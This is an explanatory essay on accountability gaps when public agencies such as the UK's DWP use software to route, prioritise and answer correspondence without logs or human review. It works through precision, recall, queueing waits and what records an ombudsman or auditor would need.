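# Automated routing, prioritisation and replies without logs or human review: the accountability gap and how to close it

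## What these systems do and what accountability requires

Organisations that receive large numbers of letters, calls and applications often use software to sort them before staff see them. The software performs up to three functions. Routing sends a case to a queue, team or process based on a label the system assigns. Prioritisation uses a score, rank or urgency flag to set the order in which staff handle waiting cases. An automated reply is a message that software writes, whether the software sends it directly or a staff member approves it first.

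Usually one organisation, the provider, develops a system or puts it on the market, and another, the deployer, uses it. For example, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crime in England and Wales, deploys a program that drafts letters. NTT Data UK played the central part in developing it, according to the CPS's official record, *Correspondence Drafting Tool*. A person who gets one of the letters deals only with the CPS.

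### One letter, three functions

Suppose a woman writes to a benefits agency. She gives her new address, asks why last month's payment never came, and adds at the end that she has been skipping meals so her children can eat. The agency scans the letter and software turns the scan into text.

The system first labels each letter and routes it to a team. If a letter opens with a change of address and then reports a missing payment, the system might label it "Change of address" and send it to the team that updates records, which does not deal with missing payments. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, published by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes how the department labels its post in much this way, using nine themes.

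The letter then needs a place in the queue. The DWP runs a separate scanner that lists potentially vulnerable senders so that staff can retrieve the original and decide whether to step in. Another DWP tool predicts a risk of harm from the words in claimants' online messages (PublicTechnology, *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm*, 2025). The woman has written nothing about suicide or violence, so a tool tuned to such words could easily leave her letter in its ordinary place in the queue.

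The last step is the reply, which thanks her for the new address and confirms that the agency has updated its records. Software might send this on its own, but two UK departments have more cautious arrangements. The DfE's *Correspondence Drafter* describes a language model at the education department that drafts letters, which used to take staff about 30 minutes each by hand. Staff review every draft. The FCDO's *Correspondence Triage* describes a foreign ministry tool that only suggests standard answers to repeat enquiries and leaves the writing and signing to officials.

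Nobody has refused the woman anything. Her file holds a letter, a corrected address and a polite answer, and she still has no money.

### How software arrives at a label, a score or a text

A fixed rule assigns a label when a letter meets a condition that somebody wrote down, such as "if the letter contains 'new address', label it change of address". With keyword weights, somebody assigns points to words and the program adds them up to get a score. A classifier calculates its own weights from letters that staff have already labelled, then gives a new letter the label with the highest score. The developer of a large language model trains it on a vast body of text to predict the next word. Given a letter and an instruction, the model produces a reply one word at a time, and it produces a label in the same way if instructed to.

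The technique behind a system limits what an inspector can find out about it. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems on this basis. An auditor can read hand-coded rules, though thousands of them may interact in ways no one can follow. Glass-box systems learn their weights from data, but an expert can still examine those weights. Experts cannot easily examine black-box systems in this way, so the auditor has to test their behaviour from outside. General-purpose systems, including language models, add the difficulty that an external company trained the model on data the deployer cannot inspect. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that if someone asks a language model why it chose a label, nothing guarantees that the answer reflects the actual basis of the output.

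More elaborate techniques sort letters better, within limits. *AI Appeals Processor* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) compared five programs that classified citizens' letters to a Russian-speaking public agency as complaints, applications or proposals. On 1,500 test letters, a simple word-count classifier matched an expert panel's label 72% of the time and a pre-trained language model 82%. Individual officials matched it 67% of the time. Beskorovainyi led development of the product that contains the classifier, so the comparison deserves some caution, but his analysis of the mistakes is candid and probably more useful than the ranking. Nearly half the errors made by the program the agency put into service came from confusing complaints with applications, which overlap in the statute itself. In a sample of 100 misclassified letters, 42 contained two requests of different types. A system that allows only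 one label per letter cannot classify such letters correctly, including the woman's letter.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a flag works. Precision is the share of flagged cases that deserved the flag, and recall is the share of cases deserving a flag that received one.

Suppose ten letters arrive, four of them from people in serious difficulty. The tool flags five letters, three from people in serious difficulty and two harmless. Three of the five flags are correct, so precision is 60%. The tool has found three of the four people, so recall is 75%. If the agency lowers the score at which a flag appears, the tool might flag eight letters and catch all four people. Recall then rises to 100%, precision falls to 50%, and staff have three more letters to read immediately. Engineering cannot determine the right threshold, because the choice depends on how the agency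 weighs staff time against the risk of missing someone in serious difficulty.

Overall accuracy can hide all this. A tool that flags nothing gets six of these ten letters right. If only one letter in a hundred needed a flag, the same tool would be 99% accurate and still miss every letter that needed one.

Recall is also harder to measure than precision. Staff who open every flagged letter will soon find the two false alarms, but nobody has a reason to look for the missed letter among the five unflagged ones. An agency can therefore measure the tool's recall only if someone reads a sample of the unflagged post.

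### From the counter to the design office

Officials had wide discretion long before computers sorted cases. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called officials who deal with the public face to face "street-level bureaucrats", and argued that their daily choices are in effect the policy. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces what happened to that discretion in the Netherlands. Student-grant officials once knew their applicants personally and could award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s an official could do little more than accept or reject the decision the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in forms, the computer issued the decision, and a person assessed an application only if the student formally objected. Speeding fines were similarly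 automated from 1990.

Bovens and Zouridis grant that this removed a good deal of arbitrariness, but they worry that discretion had moved to system designers, legal staff and IT experts. These people now chose how to define vague terms and how to turn the law into decision trees, and an administrative court later rejected one such choice, on students' travel expenses. Bovens and Zouridis also saw a danger of rigidity, since a program leaves out anything its designers gave it no field for.

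*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), a follow-up to earlier work, reports that in 2014 computers made 77% of Dutch decisions on child-benefit applications and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Officials handled only the returns that a set of fraud-risk rules had set aside, so automated routing determined whose returns a person would handle.

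Not everyone accepts that discretion simply moved upstream. Zouridis and colleagues report a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar in which front-line discretion survived but became harder to see. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) argues that newer AI redistributes discretion among levels and roles, and may increase both discretion and accountability. The claim that both may increase is still mostly a research agenda. For someone trying to find out what happened to a letter, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because on all these accounts somebody made a choice that the case file may not show.

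This history concerns forms. Bovens and Zouridis observed that automation suits laws with an if/then structure, and a form records the "if" in its own box. A letter has no such box, and its meaning depends on context. IDM's *UK Crown Prosecutor pilots use of GenAI* reports that the CPS, for this reason, judged language models more suitable than conventionally programmed solutions for help with correspondence. Language models accept and produce free text, so they have extended automation to the part of the work that people were still doing.

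Agents are language models that can open files and take actions in sequence. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Read and Ignore* that earlier systems took discretion away from front-line staff, whereas agents exercise it themselves. The researchers gave ten models simulated public-service files and vague instructions such as "Do what you want." The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%, and some of the documents contradicted the records. Most of the models were at least a year old, and newer ones may well do better, but an agent given a vague instruction still makes a choice that no designer made in advance.

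### What it means to be accountable

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability in a way that can be checked, and more narrowly than the common use of the word for almost anything good about government. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum must be able to ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor must face possible consequences. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an audit office, an ombudsman or a professional body. Consequences can be informal. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anyone but often secure redress. An agency that describes its sorting software on a web page is transparent, but this alone does not make it accountable, because no particular forum has to examine the information.

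Bovens was writing about European institutions, but his definition can be applied to the woman's letter. If she complains to an ombudsman, the agency must first inform the ombudsman of what it did. For that it needs a record of the text the software received, the label and score it gave, the reply, and what staff did. Without that record, the agency can describe how the system normally works but not how it handled her letter. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who similarly lists establishing the facts first among the things accountability involves.

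Next, the ombudsman asks why. A justification gives reasons for doing one thing when another was possible, so the ombudsman has to ask someone who could have acted otherwise and can answer for what was done. A clerk who could not change the label is a poor person to ask.

Outsiders often cannot tell which of many officials contributed what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. One remedy is to hold the organisation to account instead of a person, and that may be enough for compensation. But an organisation answers through people, and if none of them could have altered the outcome of this case, the agency can defend only its design: the nine labels, the threshold and the decision to send replies without anyone reading them. Somebody chose that design, so the person who can answer may be either a reviewer of the individual letter or the manager who approved the design, and a forum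 needs to know which.

### Three kinds of record

A technical log records errors and response times, such as the 1.8 seconds the classifier took to answer, so that engineers can find faults. Agencies sometimes assure a complainant that "the system logs everything", which is often true of this kind of log. A decision log automatically records, at the time, what the system received, what it put out and what was done with the case. An audit trail links these records with records of human actions, so that an outsider can follow one case from arrival to outcome. For the woman's letter, the three would differ roughly as follows.

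| Record | Typical contents | What an outsider can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Technical log | Time of request, response time, no error | The software was running |
| Decision log | Text of the letter, label "change of address", urgency score, queue, reply | How the system handled this letter |
| Audit trail | All of that, plus the software version, who approved it, who opened the letter, what they changed and when, and whether the payment was made | How the outcome came about and who could have changed it |

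A small design choice can determine whether a system preserves a record of what the human reviewer did. At the agency Beskorovainyi describes, an operator confirmed or corrected every label, and the system stored each field's value before and after the operator's review. If it had kept only the final label, nobody could have told a correction from a confirmation.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses "audit trail" to mean a history of the model itself, covering its data, tests, changes and approvals, in a form that reveals tampering. In one scenario, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators need to know which version and instructions were live that day and who authorised them. Such details are often scattered across configuration files, engineering tools and email threads. A trail that starts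 from one person's case has to link to this history, most obviously through a version number in the decision log.

### Reviewing a case and overseeing a system

Human review means that a person who can change the result examines a case or an output. An override is a recorded change that a person makes to the system's label, rank or reply. For example, a clerk replaces "change of address" with "missing payment" and the system stores the change.

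Meaningful human involvement requires someone with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. The Dutch grant officials of the early 1980s were formally responsible for every decision, but in practice they just pressed a button. Even people who have all four can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough or to miss what it failed to flag. Bovens and Zouridis cite an early example from 2000, in which civil servants made most of their errors where an expert system gave incomplete support and they relied on it too heavily.

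Under data protection law, a solely automated decision is one that an organisation takes without meaningful human involvement, and safeguards apply if its effects are significant. A high-risk system is one in a category for which the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires measures such as logging and human oversight.

Overseeing the whole system is a different job from reviewing single cases. Overseers watch error rates, read samples of unflagged post, and have the power to move a threshold or switch the tool off. Bovens and Zouridis proposed that parliaments or audit offices supervise the design of systems, and separately that citizens have hardship clauses and a member of staff who will assess their individual situation on request. An overseer who learns that recall is 75% knows that the tool misses one in four of the people it should flag, but does not know that one of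 them is the woman who mentioned hunger in the last line of her letter. A clerk who opens her letter can help her the same day, but cannot tell from that one letter whether the error is rare or the tool usually misses letters like hers.

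## How to tell whether a label or queue position decides an outcome

Software read the woman's letter, labelled it, put it in a queue and sent an acknowledgement. An agency could describe all of this as administration, since none of these steps looks like a decision about her money. Whether one of them was a decision in effect depends on how long the letter sat with the wrong team, whether anyone there read to the last line, and how long she could manage without the payment. These are mostly facts about the organisation, and someone with no technical training can usually find them out.

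### A test for each automated step

1. List every automated step between the arrival of a case and its outcome.
2. For each step, work out what would happen to the same case if it got the other label.
3. Find out whether anyone later looks at the case afresh, and how soon.
4. Find out whether a deadline, a loss or a danger falls within that wait.

A step shapes the outcome if the two labels lead to different treatment and harm can occur before someone looks at the case afresh. Suppose a clerk on the records team opens each letter the same morning, reads all of it and passes on anything about payments. The wrong label then delays the woman's case by a few hours. If the clerk instead gets to her letter after three weeks, updates the address and closes the case, the label has decided the outcome.

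People compiling the list tend to leave out menus that ask the sender to pick a subject, filters for junk and duplicates, and rules that close a case after a month of silence. The absence of a flag also belongs on the list, because a tool that marks some messages as urgent leaves all the others in their ordinary place, and nothing on anyone's screen shows this.

A good way to tell whether a label decides an outcome is to take one letter, change only its label, and follow both versions to the end. This is better than asking the organisation what happens under the other label. Organisations often answer that a member of staff makes every decision, which may well be true, but staff can only decide the cases that reach them.

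A person takes a fresh look at a case if they see the original, not just the label, and can change what happens next. A clerk who opens the letter on a screen headed "Change of address", with the new address already filled in, may not be taking a fresh look. The time until a fresh look needs to be given as a number, and the slowest cases are more informative than the average.

A step can shape an outcome without meeting the legal tests for a significant decision.

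### A routing label

Claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age, write to the DWP through an online "journal". According to the DWP's staff guidance, *Journal messaging*, claimants must pick a category before sending a message, and the category determines who receives it. Payments and service issues go to a case manager, while appointments and notes about looking for work go to a work coach. Here the claimant chooses the label and the software only acts on it, but the same test applies. A question about a missing payment, sent under "Message my work coach", reaches someone who may be unable to deal with it. Under the guidance, staff should then redirect the message by changing its category, a rule that the records team that got the woman's letter did not have. If staff follow it, a wrong category adds one extra wait, and it has little effect on the outcome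 as long as somebody opens the message promptly.

The tool in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* is a harder case. People who cannot cover their bills until their first Universal Credit payment can ask for an advance, and a classifier assesses each request for fraud risk before the DWP pays. At least one caseworker then takes a fresh look at each flagged request, so the DWP can fairly say that software refuses nobody. But the advance is meant to cover the time until the first payment, and each day of checking uses up part of that time. If an honest applicant's check lasts beyond the first payment, the label has the same effect as a refusal. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that, after nearly five years of use, the department admitted the tool needs retraining because it "is not working as effectively as we would expect".

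A document can also stay in the wrong place for a long time when no classifier is involved. After the death of Nazerine Anderson, a Universal Credit claimant, a coroner found six missed opportunities at the DWP and warned of a risk of future deaths (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Prevention of future deaths report*). Disability News Service quotes the coroner on a written request from Anderson's daughter, which sat in a separate DWP computer system for four months. Staff did not act on it even after it reached the main system. Nobody has blamed an automated label for this, but the case shows that a misplaced document can realistically wait four months, and that it can reach the right place without anyone looking at it afresh.

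### A reply that says there is no claim

Suppose a man who works part-time asks whether he can get help with his rent, and an automated reply wrongly tells him that people in work have no claim. A correct reply would have led him to apply, and an official would have assessed his application. Instead he gives up. Without an application, there is no case in any queue, so nobody has a reason to look again. If the agency does not backdate the benefit, he loses a month's money for every month that passes.

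This is probably the most damaging of the three errors, although the software only supplied information. Somebody may still find a letter with the wrong label, but the man's case can only come to light if he writes again, which the reply discourages him from doing. Having a member of staff approve the reply before it goes out would help if that person checks the text against his circumstances as well as checking its tone and spelling.

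A person who has had a formal refusal is somewhat better placed, because they can challenge it. In Universal Credit, the first step is a "mandatory reconsideration", a request that the DWP look at its decision again. *You reap what you code* (2023), a study by the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), found that the online system had no function for requesting one. Claimants could ask in the journal, but CPAG found officials obstructing such requests, and the DWP froze the journal when it refused a claim or ended an award. CPAG also found that the online account did not state claimants' appeal rights accurately. The DWP may have changed some of this since. Still, Lewis (2026), in *Getting Answers from the Department for Work and Pensions*, told the House of Commons about a chronically ill constituent who had lost Universal Credit and struggled for more than a year to get an answer. That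 is one MP's account, but it is a reason to ask for figures when an organisation says that people can always challenge a mistake.

Replies can be designed so that they cannot do this kind of harm. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a medical triage system that sends every patient a receipt, a queue position and an instruction on how to escalate. The text has the same structure whatever urgency label the system assigns, because a patient who reads "routine" might conclude it is safe to stay at home. A benefits agency could likewise confirm receipt, explain how to reach a person, and leave questions of entitlement to someone who has assessed the case. The drawback is that the many people whom the software would have answered correctly get a less helpful reply.

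### What a place in the queue costs

An urgency flag affects people only by changing how long they wait, so its effect can be calculated. Alan Cobham published the formula in 1954 in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*. His example was a crowded communication channel on which urgent messages go ahead of routine ones.

Take an office where staff handle flagged cases first, keep to order of arrival within each group, and finish the case in hand before starting another. A flagged case waits for the case in hand and for the flagged cases ahead of it. An unflagged case waits for all of those, for the unflagged cases ahead of it, and also for every flagged case that arrives while it is waiting, as Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, sets out term by term. That last group makes low priority expensive, because a longer wait gives more cases time to overtake. The average waits are:

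Flagged wait = R ÷ (1 − u)

Unflagged wait = R ÷ [(1 − u) × (1 − b)]

R is the average work left on the current case when a new one arrives, u is the share of staff time spent on flagged cases, and b is the share spent on all cases.

Suppose an office can handle ten cases an hour and nine arrive, at random times and with widely varying handling times. If staff take cases in order of arrival, the average wait is 54 minutes. Now suppose a tool flags a fifth of the cases as urgent, and staff take those first. Staff are busy 90% of the time, and with handling times this variable, a case in progress has an average of six minutes left, so R is 0.9 × 6, or 5.4 minutes. Flagged cases take up a fifth of that 90%, so u is 0.18. The average wait is 5.4 ÷ 0.82, or about 6.6 minutes, for flagged cases and 5.4 ÷ (0.82 × 0.1), or about 66 minutes, for unflagged ones. The same calculations follow for a quieter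 office and a busier one.

| Arrivals per hour (capacity 10) | Wait in order of arrival | Wait if flagged | Wait if not flagged | Cost of a missed flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 6.7 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 9 | 54 minutes | 6.6 minutes | 66 minutes | 59 minutes |
| 9.9 | 9.9 hours | 7.4 minutes | 12.3 hours | 12.2 hours |

Between the last two rows, arrivals rise by only a tenth, but the delay caused by a missed flag grows from about an hour to about half a day, even though the tool makes the same mistakes. An organisation that checked its tool in a quiet month and found that errors caused delays of a few minutes therefore needs to check again when it gets busy or loses staff.

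These are averages, and individual waits vary a great deal. In the office with nine arrivals an hour and no flags, about one case in eight waits more than two hours. The formula also describes one person working without a break, so it doesn't forecast waits in a real office with several staff and a closing time. It stops working when more cases arrive than staff can handle, as Cobham (1955) acknowledged in *Priority Assignment*, a correction to his own paper. With eleven arrivals an hour, the backlog grows by one case an hour. Staff would still reach flagged cases in about eight minutes, so the growing backlog consists entirely of unflagged cases.

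Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, include recall in the calculation. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration and studied software that moves suspicious scans up a radiologist's list. The average wait for people who deserve a flag is the flagged wait multiplied by recall, plus the unflagged wait multiplied by the share the tool misses. With recall of 80% and nine arrivals an hour, that comes to about 18 minutes, compared with 54 without the tool. But only the four in five who are flagged benefit, waiting about seven minutes on average. The fifth who are missed wait over an hour on average, longer than they would without the tool.

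### Who pays for a flag

*The M/G/1 priority system*, a set of lecture notes on queues, proves that when the order does not depend on how long each case takes, a flag can only move waiting from one person to another. The average wait, weighted by the work each group brings, stays the same. In the example, a fifth of 6.6 minutes plus four-fifths of 66 minutes gives 54 minutes, the same average as without the flag.

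False alarms therefore lengthen the wait for other cases as well as taking up staff time. If the tool flagged half of all cases instead of a fifth, the flagged cases would wait about 10 minutes and the rest about 98. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) simulated this effect for brain scans in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*. One tool flagged strokes caused by a blocked artery, but no tool looked for bleeding around the brain, which is also urgent. With the tool at its most useful setting, patients with bleeding waited up to about 15 minutes longer than without it. As the researchers made the tool flag more scans, that delay grew to about 50 minutes. A benefits agency that flags messages about suicide could delay a letter about hunger in the same way, though the risk is smaller.

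An urgent label also can't guarantee a short wait if most patients have one. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026) simulated an outpatient clinic in which an AI system cut the average wait for critical patients from 36 minutes to 7.5, but raised it from 32 to 52 for the group just below critical and from 34 to 142 for low-urgency patients. A simple rule-based ordering got critical patients seen in under a minute. These comparisons are loose because the AI system moved patients between groups, raising the priority of about 111 of the 161 whose symptoms looked minor. It may have been right about many of them.

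Some designs allow for doubtful labels. *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification* (1961) proposed a "mixed" group for customers whom nobody could classify with certainty. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) develops a rule for ordering cases that accounts for the classifier's known error rates. In *KinyaMed*, cases that the model could not classify go straight after the critical ones and ahead of those labelled urgent or routine, on the reasoning that a lack of information about a patient does not show that the patient is safe. The woman's letter would fit such a group well because of its two subjects and its last line.

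### The DWP's urgent message flag

The DWP tool that checks claimants' journal messages for a risk of harm suits the test because the department has published figures for it. DWP's official record, *Urgent Journal Messages*, describes a program that scores each message with keyword weights and highlights it in red for the case manager if the score passes a threshold. The tool runs on about 2 million messages a month, and in 2024 its precision was 15.3% and its recall 79.7%.

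Flagged messages stand out on the dashboard, and the rest wait their ordinary turn. Case managers review unflagged messages afresh, but the DWP gives no figure for how soon. It built the tool to find messages from people who could come to harm while waiting, so a missing flag can decide whether someone who should have had one gets help in time.

The number of people in that position depends on how many messages are urgent, which the DWP does not publish. If 1% were urgent, there would be 20,000 urgent messages a month. The tool would find 79.7% of them, or 15,940, and miss 4,060. Since only 15.3% of its flags are correct, it would raise about 104,000 flags in total.

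| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 15,940 | 4,060 | 20,000 |
| Not urgent | about 88,000 | about 1,892,000 | 1,980,000 |
| Total | about 104,000 | about 1,896,000 | 2,000,000 |

The 1% share of urgent messages is an assumption, and the results change in proportion to it. At 0.1%, the tool would miss about 400 urgent messages a month. The DWP developed the model on 53,635 urgent messages and 5,354,268 others, which is close to one in a hundred, but the others were a random sample, so the ratio may not match real traffic. The DWP could largely resolve this uncertainty by publishing how many messages the tool flags each month. Based on the department's own precision and recall figures, the number of urgent messages is a little under a fifth of the number flagged.

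The DWP fairly comments that low precision, here 15.3%, is to be expected for so rare an outcome. A false alarm takes a case manager little time to read, while a miss could do far more harm. The false alarms also don't delay other messages much. If about 5% of messages are flagged, and these take no longer to handle than others, then by the formula the remaining messages wait only about 5% longer than they would in order of arrival. This includes any urgent messages the tool misses.

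### Why recall may be lower than it looks

The model learned from flags that specialist staff had applied by hand under the previous process. These staff considered only messages containing particular keywords, which a message such as "I've been skipping meals so the kids can eat" could easily lack. DWP acknowledges that urgent messages without the keywords may therefore count as non-urgent in the data.

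This affects the measurement as well as the model. The department does not explain how it calculated the 79.7% recall. If it compared the tool's flags with labels from the same source, an urgent message without a keyword would not count as a miss, because nobody had labelled it urgent. If there were 5,000 such messages a month on top of the 20,000 and the tool caught none, recall would be 64% (15,940 out of 25,000), and the tool would miss about 9,000 urgent messages a month. The measured precision could be too low, because a correct flag on a message without keywords would count as a false alarm.

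### Why missed messages stay hidden

Case managers can remove a wrong flag as soon as they open the message, but they can correct a miss only if they reach the message in the ordinary course of work, recognise that it was urgent and add a flag by hand. The department's guidance tells staff to highlight worrying messages that the system failed to flag. But on the 1% assumption, only about one unflagged message in 470 is urgent, and by the time someone reads it the danger may have passed or the harm may have happened. The case manager will deal with the person first, and a late flag won't help that person, so some misses probably never enter the data.

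Retraining the model also uses the flags that staff apply. If most corrections concern messages the tool had flagged, the next version will learn to raise fewer false alarms but will learn little about what the old one missed. Worse, a missed message that nobody corrected may be labelled non-urgent in the new training data.

The department's routine monitoring is unlikely to reveal this. The DWP tracks accuracy and precision on a dashboard and can retrain the model if either becomes unacceptable, but it does not list recall among the dashboard measures. On the 1% assumption, the tool is about 95% accurate, which is less accurate than a tool that flagged nothing. Raising the threshold would normally increase both precision and accuracy, but the tool would miss more urgent messages. Somebody has estimated recall at least once, since a figure has been published, but the DWP does not describe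 any regular sampling of unflagged messages.

### How good is the department's defence?

On the risk of missed messages, the DWP says that it uses the tool "for prioritisation rather than decision making" and that all messages will get a reply through its usual processes. PublicTechnology also reports that a case manager reads every message, flagged or not. Many systems that file or close cases automatically lack this kind of safeguard, but how much it protects people depends on how long the usual processes take.

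The evidence on this is thin, and most of it predates the published record. In 2022 an MP asked for the average response time to journal messages. The minister's reply (Rutley, 2022, *Universal Credit*) gave no figure. He said that staff monitored entries daily and that "not every entry requires a response", which is hard to reconcile with the assurance that all messages get one. *You may be the appointee* (Hughes and Dutton), a discussion among welfare advisers from around 2019, includes a DWP letter stating that there was "no target time" for replies and that a claimant with an urgent enquiry should phone. It also describes a claimant facing bailiffs who wanted payment within 14 days. Six days after posting an urgent message, she had heard nothing, and she could not use the phone, so someone else had to call for her. This is a single anecdote, but it meets every condition of the test, and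 a tool that looks for signs of harm might not flag a message about council tax arrears.

The Independent reported the National Audit Office's finding that the DWP had published little about the standard of service customers could expect. The National Audit Office's *Work coach shortage leads DWP to reduce support for Universal Credit claimants* found that in the first half of 2024–25 the department had on average 2,100 fewer work coaches than it estimated it needed. Work coaches are not the case managers who use the red flags, so the shortage doesn't show how long an unflagged message waits. But it suggests that parts of the service are near the busy end of the queue table, where a missed flag does the most harm.

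The department's other argument is stronger. Under the previous process, staff took over 24 hours to flag a message by hand. The tool presumably flags the messages it finds much sooner, and the old process, which considered only messages with keywords, would have missed many of the people the tool misses. The tool may therefore well be an improvement for almost everyone. However, the 24 hours covers only the time to a flag, and the claimant is waiting for a response. Case managers look at their dashboards "periodically", and the DWP does not publish how long they take to act on a flag.

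A tool can be better than what it replaced and still decide what happens to some of the people it sorts. To find out how often this happens, the DWP would need to compare the time from arrival to first human action for flagged and unflagged urgent messages. The department entered "N/A" in the record's section on appeals and review. That is consistent with its view that the flag is not a decision, but the record describes no way for claimants to find out that their urgent message was not flagged.

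## What cannot be established without a log or a reviewer

Suppose the woman who reported the missing payment writes again four months later, this time to complain. The agency finds her first letter, the corrected address and its polite reply. The software kept no record of how it sorted the letter, and nobody on the records team remembers it. Anyone who looks into the matter now, whether for her, for a court or for an audit office, will want answers to five questions:

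1. What happened to this case?
2. Which version of the software and which rules applied that day?
3. Who could have stopped it?
4. Did like cases get like treatment?
5. Is the fault recurring?

A lack of evidence usually hurts the person complaining. In an ordinary civil claim, whoever brings the claim must show that their account is more likely than not to be true, and this burden of proof remains even if the other side kept no records. An adjudicator can sometimes ease it by drawing an adverse inference, that is, by assuming that a party failed to produce evidence because it would not have helped them. Auditors do not have to prove a claim, but they cannot vouch for something that left no evidence.

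### The evidence behind each answer

To find out what happened to the letter, an investigator needs a decision log, above all the text the software received, which may differ from the letter itself. If the scanner garbled the woman's last line, the classifier never received that line intact, and the agency needs to fix its scanning. Without a log, she can still prove that she wrote in March and had no money in July, which may be enough for an ombudsman to find delay. But she can't prove that a label caused the delay, which she would need to do if she wants the agency to change how it labels letters.

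Running the old letter through the software again may not show how the tool handled it the first time, because the settings may have changed. Suppose the tool flagged letters that scored 0.7 or more in March, the agency lowered the threshold to 0.6 in May, and her letter scores 0.65. A rerun in July flags the letter, although the tool would not have flagged it in March, and the agency tells her in good faith that the tool works. To prevent this mistake, the agency needs a dated history of its thresholds, labels and model versions, and of any instructions it gave a language model. Even with that history, a language model can give a different answer to the same letter on a second run. Without it, the woman has to challenge a rule that nobody can identify, and the agency can't show that it applied the rule it had approved.

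To establish who could have stopped the error, an investigator needs records showing who opened the letter, when, what was on their screen and whether they could change the label. If nobody opened it, the investigator needs the name of whoever approved that arrangement. Without these records, "a member of staff reviewed it" could mean ten minutes' reading or a single click. Courts may also give the organisation the benefit of the doubt. In *Mehrara* (2024), a case about visa refusals, Canada's Federal Court applied a long-standing presumption that officials have considered all the evidence before them, and left the challenger to show otherwise. A reviewer can testify, but after four months and several thousand letters will mostly be describing how they usually handle letters.

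A single file cannot show whether similar cases were treated alike. Checking that requires the inputs and outputs of many cases, with enough information about the senders to compare, say, handwritten letters with typed ones. The woman has only one letter and a suspicion, and a person who alleges unequal treatment normally has to produce some sign of it before the organisation must explain itself. A campaign group could send in pairs of test letters, but these would test only the current system. Sometimes the organisation has checked for unequal treatment but won't share the details. The DWP's annual report for 2023–24 mentioned a fairness analysis of its model for Universal Credit advances that raised no immediate concerns about discrimination. According to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, the department withheld the results because they might help fraudsters understand the model.

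Whether a fault recurs is the easiest question to overlook, because each complaint can look like a one-off. Answering it takes a count of errors and overrides over time, a regular sample of unflagged cases, and complaints linked to the labels involved. The complainant has none of this evidence, so she can't rebut the claim that her case was exceptional. An auditor can at least report that the organisation does not know whether the fault recurs, which is a useful finding.

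### The DWP's Whitemail record

The DWP uses one tool to label incoming post by theme and another to look for vulnerable senders. The two tools process about 25,000 scanned documents a day. The table compares the record that the DWP published in November 2025 with the five questions, to show how much an outsider can learn from a published description.

| Question | In the published record | Not in it |
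|---|---|---|
| What happened to this case? | A document ID that leads to the scanned letter; a theme label; a daily list of potentially vulnerable senders | The text the software classified; how long the DWP keeps labels and lists |
| Which version and rules? | The model's name, BART; the number of themes | The model version ("N/A"); the thresholds on any given date |
| Who could have stopped it? | An analytics team that checks the daily list; claims staff who are expected to assess each document | Who looked at a particular letter; any route of appeal ("N/A") |
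| Did like cases get like treatment? | Mention of an equality analysis; removal of personal data before classification | The findings of that analysis |
| Is the fault recurring? | Daily manual checks of output after launch | Error rates in live use |

With the document ID, staff can retrieve the scan and the customer's record and check what the woman wrote. But the software worked from a text version, which another program had converted from the scan, including any handwriting, with personal details removed. The DWP deletes the data used for classification and passes on only the output. If the conversion dropped the line about skipping meals, staff would see a clear plea for help in the scan but could not tell from it why the software, which has a theme for financial hardship, missed it.

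The testing was thin for a service of this size. During development, the DWP used at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two redacted real letters, and it reports that the model passed without failure. It used the same material to set the thresholds, so this was not an independent test. Even fifteen out of fifteen on an independent test would not rule out a high error rate, because a tool that mislabels 18% of letters would get that score about one time in twenty. At 25,000 documents a day, each percentage point of error means 250 mislabelled documents.

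The daily checks on real output are better evidence. The DWP reports that precision improved as staff adjusted the thresholds, but it gives no figures, and checking what the scanner listed can't reveal whom it left out. In the department's favour, the tools are an addition to the ordinary casework process, which it says is still in place. The department marks appeals "N/A" on the grounds that the output does not affect anyone's award. A label doesn't change the amount of an award, but it can affect how long someone waits for it.

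The DWP may still have internal logs. The published record has no heading for logging, so the department had no obvious place to mention them. Its developers may well keep dated settings, and it lists the Government Internal Audit Agency among those that assessed the tools. "N/A" beside the model version could mean that whoever filled in the form had no version number to hand. A claimant's adviser should request the missing information: the history of the thresholds, the daily lists, the label on the letter and the retention period for each.

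### Finding out that software was involved

The DWP has at least published a record. A person who doesn't know that software sorted their letter has no reason to ask which version was used. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees freedom of information in Australia, examined how easily people can find out in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. In October 2025, its staff searched the websites of 23 agencies that Parliament had authorised to automate decisions, under a total of 64 statutes.

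Four of the 23 agencies (17%) disclosed that they made automated decisions. Nine more referred to automated decisions without confirming that they made any, and ten did not mention them. None had published a policy on automated decisions, and the four that disclosed making them were unclear about how they used automation in practice.

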